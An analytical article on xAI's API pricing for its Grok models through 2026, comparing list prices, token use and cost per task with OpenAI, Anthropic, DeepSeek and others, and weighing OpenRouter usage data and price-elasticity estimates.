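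The filing gives no separate figure for API revenue, as the newsletter theinnovationattorney points out, but the reported sources of growth suggest it was small. Revenue from "AI solutions and infrastructure" rose by $465 million in 2025. Subscriptions to X and Grok contributed $365 million and data licensing $88 million, which leaves $12 million for everything else. If API sales are part of that remainder, they grew by at most $12 million, unless something else in it shrank. Low API prices are therefore unlikely to have caused much of the $6.4 billion loss.

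xAI's behavior in May also fits poorly with buying market share at any cost. Five days before SpaceX filed, xAI withdrew its cheapest models. The Anthropic lease did far more for the listing than a busy API could have done. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts it at $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI business's entire revenue in 2025. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Krietzberg that the deal would help "shore up" SpaceX's finances before the listing. xAI may have sold Grok 4.3 below cost, but nothing in the accounts demonstrates it.

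### Can rivals copy a low price?

The main objection to competing on price is that rivals can do the same. DeepSeek had discounted its V4 Pro before Grok 4.3 went on sale, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna on July 30. OpenAI also lowered the price of its mid-range model, Terra, by 20% to $2/$12 that day but left its most powerful version unchanged, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to efficiency gains. By mid-August, Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) was describing a price war in which Anthropic sold its new Claude Opus 5 at half the price of its most capable model.

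The usual argument for a low price is that it gets customers to try a model, and some of them stay out of habit. OpenRouter tested something close to this when it sold OpenAI's Terra and Luna models at a 50% discount from July 27 to August 14, on top of OpenAI's own price cuts from July 30. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Terra rose to 5.6 times its earlier level and use of Luna to 13.8 times, while use of Sol, which was not discounted, rose by only 11%. About three quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models.

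About 32% of the customers who had used Terra or Luna during the discount used them again in the six days after it ended, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. Total use was higher than during the discount, so the customers who stayed must have included some very large ones. This is encouraging for the habit argument, but six days is a short time to establish a habit, and Luna's customers were still paying 80% less than its original price.

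Economists measure this kind of response as price elasticity, the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price. If the elasticity is −1, a small price cut leaves revenue about the same. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of −1.11 by comparing daily use across companies that sold access to the same open-weight model at different prices. They controlled for lasting differences between sellers and for changes in each model's popularity.

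Applied to Grok 4.3, that estimate is not very encouraging. The price cut saved OpenRouter's early customers about 41% compared with Grok 4.20's launch price, so they paid 0.585 times as much for the same tokens. The predicted effects on use and revenue are

use: 0.585^(−1.11) = 1.81

revenue: 0.585 × 1.81 = 1.06

xAI would process 81% more tokens for 6% more money. That is a good trade if machines are idle and a bad one if another company would rent them.

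The true response could be larger or smaller. Switching between two sellers of an identical model is easy, so customers may respond less when they have to change models to get a lower price. OpenRouter's software also makes some of the choices between sellers based on price. The estimate's margin of error is wide enough that revenue could just as well have fallen. Demirer and colleagues expect stronger effects over longer periods, as companies find new uses for cheaper models.

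Other studies of OpenRouter found that surprisingly few customers switched because of price alone. Nagle and Yue (2025) calculated that closed models kept about 80% of tokens even though they cost six times as much as open ones on average. Tunguz (2025) reports a similar split and concludes that closed providers keep their pricing power for critical work. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of the companies on Azure used a single model in a given month, and that most of the others gave one model over 90% of their use. A supplier therefore gains a lot by becoming a company's main choice, but most companies that try a second model use it very little.

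xAI's own experience gives the habit argument little support. Grok Code Fast 1 brought new use to OpenRouter without visibly taking any from the leading rivals, according to Demirer and colleagues. In December 2025 it was first in programming with 29.9% of tokens, as OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* showed. Aigazine, a small news site, reported that xAI had led the whole marketplace for almost three months, with a share of 25.2%. By mid-April 2026, xAI's share was about 1%.

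### Use on OpenRouter before and after the cut

The April figure comes from Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), which put xAI at 1.0% of tokens and 0.3% of spending over four weeks. It is probably too low, because Codesota recorded zero for any company outside the top nine in a given week. The table lists it with other figures for xAI's models.

| Date | Models and period | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
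| November 27, 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast, one day | 253 billion |
| Mid-March to mid-April 2026 | All xAI models, average week | 184 billion |
| About April 30 | Grok 4.3, one day | 1.5 billion |
| May 21 | Grok 4.3, one week | 69.4 billion |
| May 27 | Grok 4.3, one week | 90.3 billion |
| May 27 | Grok 4.20, one week | 22.7 billion |

Customers did come to Grok 4.3. Its weekly use on OpenRouter grew by 30%, from 69.4 billion tokens as of May 21 to 90.3 billion as of May 27. By then it handled four times as many tokens as Grok 4.20, which OpenRouter (2026) listed at the same price. Some of the growth may have come from customers who lost the Fast models on May 15, and they would have been paying more than before.

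Even so, Grok 4.3's best recorded week, at 90 billion tokens, was little more than a third of what Grok 4.1 Fast had processed in a single day in November, according to Aigazine. That day came eight days after Grok 4.1 Fast's release, when curiosity was high, so it exaggerates the model's normal use. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) puts OpenRouter's total at about 250 trillion tokens a month in June, or 58 trillion a week. Grok 4.3's best week would be less than 0.2% of that weekly total.

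xAI may have earned more from fewer tokens. Codesota estimated an average price of $0.55 per million tokens for xAI's models before the cut, which gives about $100,000 a week. At the $1.34 average for Grok 4.3's early traffic, its use and Grok 4.20's in late May would have been worth about $150,000 a week, on roughly 40% fewer tokens. If Codesota missed even one of the four weeks, though, most of the increase in revenue disappears. Either amount is trivial beside Anthropic's rent of almost $290 million a week.

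Grok 4.3 never became one of OpenRouter's leading models. In mid-September, OpenRouter's rankings had no Grok model in the top ten by tokens, and the tenth-ranked model had 2.43 trillion. In the week of October 19, OpenRouter again listed no Grok model among the most used. DeepSeek, whose models cost less, received the largest share of requests that week, 26.5%, while the ninth-ranked company received 1.8%.

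OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch for a lower price, so this weak result is evidence against the strategy. But OpenRouter handles under 1% of the market, by Nagle and Yue's estimate. In late 2025 it processed just over a trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's own API averaged about 8.6 trillion, according to Aubakirova and Midha (2025). OpenRouter's figures omit customers who buy directly from xAI or through a cloud company.

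High rankings can also mislead, because heavy use may bring in little revenue. TBPN Digest's *Grok Code Fast dominates OpenRouter but the data flatters xAI* (2025) noted that Grok Code Fast 1 had processed 1.06 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. If all of them had been uncached input at the full price of $0.20 per million, xAI would have earned only $212,000.

### Businesses and the cloud companies

Larger businesses seemed less interested in low prices than developers on OpenRouter were. YipitData, a market research firm, found that these developers moved quickly to cheaper models while enterprises still preferred the leading ones. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), based on payments by more than 50,000 businesses, found that Anthropic's share of paying AI customers rose from 16.7% to 30.6% in one quarter, even though its prices were among the highest in the market. OpenAI's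 share slipped to 35.2%. The data cover the customers xAI hoped to win, but they predate Grok 4.3 and so don't show how those customers responded to its price.

Many large companies prefer to buy through a cloud provider whose contracts and security they have already approved. Azure offered xAI models in 2025, and xAI gained two more routes to such customers with Grok 4.3. Google released the model in preview on its cloud service on May 27, limited to 540,000 input tokens and 80,000 output tokens a minute. That is enough for four standard jobs a minute, which suits a trial better than a large product. Google also capped each request at 200,000 tokens, a fifth of what the model could handle.

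Amazon followed on June 15, when it added xAI as a model provider on its Bedrock service. According to AWS, Grok 4.3 runs there on Amazon's system for serving models. Sales through Bedrock could therefore bring xAI revenue without occupying machines that xAI could rent to Anthropic or Google. Neither Amazon nor xAI has published what share of the price xAI receives or how many customers use the model.

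## The return to $2 and $6, July to December 2026

xAI raised the price of its top model to $2/$6 with the release of Grok 4.5 on July 8, ten weeks after cutting it to $1.25/$2.50. Grok 4.20 had also launched at $2/$6 in March. xAI kept that price for Grok 4.6 in August and Grok 4.7 in September. The models improved quickly, but in independent tests the cost of a finished task also rose.

### Grok 4.5 and Cursor

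Grok 4.5's input price was 60% higher than Grok 4.3's, and its output price was 140% higher. The cost of the standard job rose from $0.175 to $0.32, or 83%. For the input-heavy traffic of Grok 4.3's early customers on OpenRouter, the increase would have been 71%. A customer who switched would have had to use 45% fewer tokens on the standard job to keep its cost the same. Customers did not have to switch, because xAI kept selling Grok 4.3 at its old price.

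Musk said the new model had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). Larger models usually cost more to run, which is a plausible reason for the higher price. Axios' *Scoop* pointed to another pressure, reporting that xAI had trained Grok 4.5 on the same computing capacity it was leasing to Anthropic and Google, and might have to choose between using that capacity for its own models and leasing it out.

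xAI trained the model with Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock, and the two firms exchanged data and computing power during the training, as Quartz (2026) reports. SpaceX completed the purchase on August 14, two days after the release of Grok 4.6. The Signal, a newsletter, calls it the largest acquisition of a startup on record. The deal also gave xAI a sales channel, since Cursor offered Grok 4.5 on all its plans from the first day.

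Grok 4.5's context window was 500,000 tokens, half of Grok 4.3's, and rates still doubled for inputs above 200,000 tokens. In *Notes on Grok 4.5*, Osmani warned developers to budget for the higher rate of $4/$12, because agents working on large codebases often exceed that threshold. He was impressed by the model overall, but thought an online commenter was fair to call it "not the best at anything, and not the cheapest either."

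### The "Opus-class" claim

Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". Opus had until recently been Anthropic's top line of models. According to *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026), Musk said in a follow-up post that the model was "roughly comparable" with Opus 4.7. By then Anthropic was selling the newer Opus 4.8.

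Independent scores support the claim. Grok 4.5 scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, 16 points above Grok 4.3 and two below Opus 4.8. Grok 4.3 therefore scored 38 on the version of the index then in use, down from 53 on the version Artificial Analysis used when the model launched. The table combines July scores from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) with list prices from that month. The price for GPT-5.6 Terra comes from Forkast and the price for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from PitchBook (2026).

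| Model | Intelligence Index, July 2026 | List price | Standard job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 59 | $5/$30 | $1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 56 | $5/$25 | $1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 55 | $2.50/$15 | $0.55 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 54 | $2/$6 | $0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 51 | $1/$6 | $0.22 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 51 | $1.25/$4.25 | $0.21 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 38 | $1.25/$2.50 | $0.175 |

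Grok 4.5 cost 68% less than Opus 4.8 for the standard job. Luna was a closer competitor, with the same output price as Grok 4.5 and half the input price. It cost 31% less than Grok 4.5 for the standard job and scored three points lower. Grok 4.3 now looked like poor value, because Muse Spark 1.1 scored 13 points higher for 3.5 cents more.

OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models the day after Grok 4.5 came out, and the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. By July 17, Grok 4.5 had fallen from fourth place on the index to seventh or lower.

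Grok 4.5 had greater general ability than Grok 4.3 but invented more answers. On the knowledge test AA-Omniscience, accuracy rose from 35% with Grok 4.3 to 52% with Grok 4.5, but the hallucination rate on the remaining questions rose from 25% to 54%. Out of 100 questions, Grok 4.3 would give 35 correct answers and about 16 false ones, while Grok 4.5 would give 52 correct and about 26 false. A customer whose staff could not check the answers therefore had a reason besides price to stay with Grok 4.3.

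PitchBook, which argued that Anthropic was winning on value rather than price, put the cost of a failed attempt at $17. For a job with 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens, Grok 4.5 cost about 41 cents less per attempt than Opus 4.8. At $17 per failure, a failure rate 2.4 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8's would cancel that saving.

### From price per token to cost per task

xAI's marketing for Grok 4.5 relied on token use as well as price. According to Wheatley, the company said that the model did the same work as its peers for about half the cost because it had "twice greater token efficiency". Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.5 used about 14,000 output tokens per index task, over 60% fewer than Opus 4.8. At 24% of Opus's output price, its output therefore cost less than a tenth as much. The average index task cost $0.31 in total, a fifth of the cost on Claude Sonnet 5 at maximum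 effort.

The firm's coding tests show more clearly where the savings came from. The firm ran each model in its developer's own coding program. Grok 4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5 and just below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The last column gives the cost of a task divided by the number of tokens.

| Model and program | Cost per coding task | Tokens per task | Average cost per million tokens |
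|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | $2.49 | 1.9 million | $1.31 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | $5.07 | 6.2 million | $0.82 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | $11.80 | 7.2 million | $1.64 |

Grok 4.5 cost half as much per task as GPT-5.5 but 60% more per token, even though its list prices were 60% to 80% lower. Caching is probably the reason. Cached input cost $0.50 per million tokens for both models, so xAI had no price advantage on text that an agent sent repeatedly. If more of GPT-5.5's input came from the cache, its average price per token would be lower. Artificial Analysis credited Grok's low cost to both cheap tokens and low token use, but its saving over GPT-5.5 on these tasks came entirely from using fewer tokens.

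A cost per task also means little unless the test is named. Osmani attached the $0.31 figure to the coding results, but each coding task cost eight times as much.

### Grok 4.6 at the same price

xAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12. It scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, one point behind Fable 5 and two behind Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) attributes the improvement mainly to longer training, including on AI-generated reasoning data. xAI also offered a faster edition at double the price.

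Anthropic had charged $5/$25 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so keeping a price flat from one leading model to the next was less unusual than Artificial Analysis (2026) suggested.

Cached input for Grok 4.6 cost $0.50 per million tokens, which may have been an increase. Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.5's cached rate as $0.50 in July but $0.30 in August, so xAI may have lowered it in between. For a standard job with 90,000 of its 100,000 input tokens cached, the higher rate adds 11%, bringing the cost to 18.5 cents, compared with 8.1 cents on Grok 4.3.

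The average index task cost $0.84 on Grok 4.6, compared with $0.31 on Grok 4.5 a month earlier. The model may not account for all of this increase. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored two points higher in August than in July, which suggests the firm revised its tests or scoring. Grok 4.6 also had a new "xhigh" effort level, according to Botmonster Tech's *Grok 4.6 undercuts Claude and GPT and still keeps pace* (2026). Even so, a customer who saw only the unchanged $2/$6 prices would not have expected a task to cost almost three times as much.

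Grok 4.6 was still cheap for its score. Botmonster Tech puts the cost of a task on Opus 5 at $2.03, 2.4 times as much as on Grok 4.6. That saving is smaller than list prices implied, since the standard job cost 3.1 times as much on Opus 5. List prices alone can't explain the lower ratio, because Opus 5's input price was 2.5 times Grok 4.6's and its output price was more than four times. Either Grok 4.6 used more tokens than Opus 5 on these tests, or caching reduced Opus 5's bill by more.

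Grok 4.6 was more economical than Opus 5 on long office projects. In AA-Briefcase, a private Artificial Analysis test of such projects, Grok took about 53 turns per task, while Opus 5 at maximum effort took 103 and used four times as much input. At list price without caching, Grok's input would have cost a tenth as much as Opus 5's. Opus 5 did better work, though, and Grok's rating was closer to Fable 5's.

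### xAI's case for Grok 4.7

xAI released Grok 4.7 on September 21, advertising it as "Twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models". The model was close to the top in quality, so the discount was relative to other models near the top. xAI had also recommended Grok 4.3 for its speed and low price in April, but that model was well behind the leaders. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a larger base model than Grok 4.6's, with longer training on problems that take many hours.

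The first chart in the post plots scores on CursorBench 4.0, a test of long coding tasks, against the average cost per task. It compares Fable 5.1, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.7 on a cost scale that runs to $18. xAI concluded that Grok 4.7 was "at the frontier in price-performance". But SpaceX had owned Cursor, which created the test, for five weeks. The chart also leaves out Grok 4.6, so existing customers could not see whether their tasks would cost more on the new model.

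The post's price table does include Grok 4.6:

| | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $2/$6 | $2/$6 | $4/$20 | $10/$50 |
| Effort setting | xhigh | high | max | max |
| CursorBench 4.0 (coding) | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 71.0% (high) | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long computer tasks) | 38.0% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
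| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |

At list prices, the "half the price" claim is accurate or an understatement. The standard job cost $0.32 on Grok 4.7, $0.80 on Sol and $2.00 on Fable 5.1. Sol's price in the table was temporarily discounted from $5/$30, so xAI did not exaggerate its price advantage over Sol. Grok 4.7 scored roughly the same as Sol on three of these tests and far higher on legal work. Fable 5.1 was well ahead on two of the three coding and computer-work tests.

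The comparison with Grok 4.6 is less fair because most of Grok 4.7's results are at xhigh effort, while Grok 4.6's are at high. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from extra reasoning that customers pay for. Grok 4.7 beat OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra by 153 Elo points in a chart of office work, but Astra isn't in the price table.

The speed claim also needs qualifying. xAI said it served Grok 4.7 at the same speed as Grok 4.6, and charged double for a fast variant with twice the output speed. At $4/$12, the standard job cost $0.64 on the fast variant, only 20% less than on Sol. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the fast variant was available only through Cursor and Grok Build, so ordinary API customers could not buy it.

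### Same list price, more expensive task

Digital Matters reported Artificial Analysis's measurements of the two models. Grok 4.7 generated about twice as many output tokens as Grok 4.6 on the same work. The effect on the standard job is easy to calculate:

Grok 4.6: 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens cost $0.20 + $0.12 = $0.32

Grok 4.7: 100,000 input tokens and 40,000 output tokens cost $0.20 + $0.24 = $0.44

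The bill rises by 37.5% although neither price has changed. The measured increase was larger:

| Model and effort | List price | Cost per index task | Compared with Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, high (default) | $2/$6 | $1.86 | |
| Grok 4.7, high (default) | $2/$6 | about $2.73 | +47% |
| Grok 4.7, xhigh | $2/$6 | $3.74 | +101% |

For a customer with this kind of work, moving to Grok 4.7 at the default setting raised costs as much as a price increase from $2/$6 to $2.94/$8.82 would have with no change in token use. The xhigh setting, which xAI used for most of its published scores, raised costs as much as an increase to $4/$12.

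Better results offset part of the increase. xAI reported that Grok 4.7 solved 71.0% of the problems on DeepSWE and Grok 4.6 solved 65.2%, both at high effort. If the cost of attempting those problems also rose by 47%, each solved problem cost about 35% more. The extra cost could be worthwhile for a company that had been paying engineers to fix the failures, but not for one whose tasks Grok 4.6 already handled reliably.

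Longer work can also push a request over the threshold for double rates. xAI said that Grok 4.7 works longer on difficult tasks, which adds to the history an agent resends. A request with 20,000 output tokens cost $0.50 with 190,000 input tokens and $1.08 with 210,000. Besides splitting the work, Digital Matters recommends compacting the history by replacing old steps with a shorter version.

Output is often a small part of the bill for such agents. In Artificial Analysis' December tests, Grok 4.6 at xhigh effort took in 4.55 billion input tokens and generated 79.9 million output tokens, or 57 input tokens for every output token (*Grok 4.6*). At list price, output would make up 5% of the bill without caching and 17% if all the input came from the cache. For customers with agents like these, the number of steps and the cached rate therefore matter more than the $6 output price.

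Cost per task also depends on which tests are used. Artificial Analysis put Grok 4.6 at $0.84 per task in August, $1.86 at high effort in September and $4.68 at xhigh effort in December, while xAI's price stayed at $2/$6. Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index between these measurements, and the effort setting was not always the same, so the figures do not show that Grok 4.6 became more than five times as expensive to use.

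### DeepSeek V4 Flash and pressure from below

While xAI moved upmarket, the cheap end of the market became much more competitive. On July 31, the day after OpenAI cut Luna's price, DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Flash, its smaller open-weight model, at $0.14/$0.27. Willison (2026) reports in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”* that it scored 50 on the Intelligence Index at about $0.028 per task. He thought it might be the best value of any model then available.

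Grok 4.3 could not compete with V4 Flash on price or quality. It scored 38 on the index both at Grok 4.5's release in July and at Grok 4.6's in August, so V4 Flash was 12 points ahead. The standard job cost less than 2 cents on V4 Flash, a ninth of the price on Grok 4.3. Even xAI's discontinued Fast models would have cost more, at 3 cents. Artificial Analysis had placed Grok 4.3 comfortably on the Pareto frontier in May, but three months after its launch the model was clearly off the frontier.

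V4 Flash scored 50 at maximum effort, and it may do worse at lower settings. In Willison's informal test, its drawing of a pelican on a bicycle was poor at the default setting and much better at high. But the cost of $0.028 per task already includes the long reasoning used to score 50. Because V4 Flash's parameters were published, companies that did not want to send data to DeepSeek could also run the model themselves.

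Grok 4.5 was in a stronger position because it scored higher than V4 Flash. In July it cost $0.31 per task, 11 times as much as V4 Flash, for a lead of four to six points. On Willison's chart, the models that beat V4 Flash cost $0.40 to $3 per task, so a buyer who needed a slightly better model had to pay much more. xAI's newer models competed above that gap, while Grok 4.3 had been left below it.

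Small models kept improving in August. Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on that month's index, the same as Luna. Grok 4.5, which has about 55 times as many parameters, scored 56.

### How rivals priced their later models

OpenAI made the largest cuts. In July it cut the prices of Luna and Terra but left Sol at $5/$30, and by August 24 it was selling Sol at a promotional $4/$20, valid until November 21, according to Botmonster Tech.

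Anthropic kept Opus at $5/$25 and Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 at twice that price. Customers who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 5 paid half as much per token and got a slightly higher index score.

In November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than the earlier Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task, according to Artificial Analysis. With Grok 4.7, xAI had raised both the score and the cost per task.

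The evidence that xAI caused any of these price changes is weak. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), published the day after Grok 4.6's release, came closest to making the link. It reported that gains by SpaceX and Meta were putting "new pressure" on OpenAI and Anthropic, and described SpaceX's and Meta's new models as combining performance and price in a way that would have been hard to imagine a year earlier. But it was describing competition in general and did not explain any particular price cut.

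Judging by its timing, Sol's promotion could have been a response to Grok 4.6. Artificial Analysis still listed Sol at $5/$30 on August 12, the day xAI released Grok 4.6 with the same score at a fraction of the price. But OpenAI had other reasons to act, since Kimi K3 scored almost as high as Grok 4.6 at the same cost per task. OpenAI credited efficiency gains for its July cuts, and Ars Technica pointed to Chinese rivals in its headline about the price war. xAI was probably one of several companies putting pressure on prices.

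### Prices in December 2026

Grok 4.7 was still xAI's newest main model at the start of December, and its last published price was $2/$6. Customers who want their requests processed only in the United States pay $2.20/$6.60.

The discount looks smaller against the wider market than it did in xAI's September comparison. On December 1, Artificial Analysis put the median price of models comparable to Grok 4.6 at $2/$10. The standard job costs $0.40 at that price and $0.32 with Grok, which is 20% less. Grok 4.6 scored 31 on the latest version of the index, 13 points below the median for comparable models. Less than four months earlier, it had tied with OpenAI's best model. The firm now recommends Grok 4.7 instead.

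Grok 4.3 was probably still on sale at $1.25/$2.50. ChangeRadar's *xAI · Grok*, a price tracker, listed it at that price on September 13, though it took part of its data from an xAI page last updated in May. xAI's own price list from October 10 gives the same rates and is stronger evidence. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also sells Grok 4.3 and lists it as active, with no withdrawal date.
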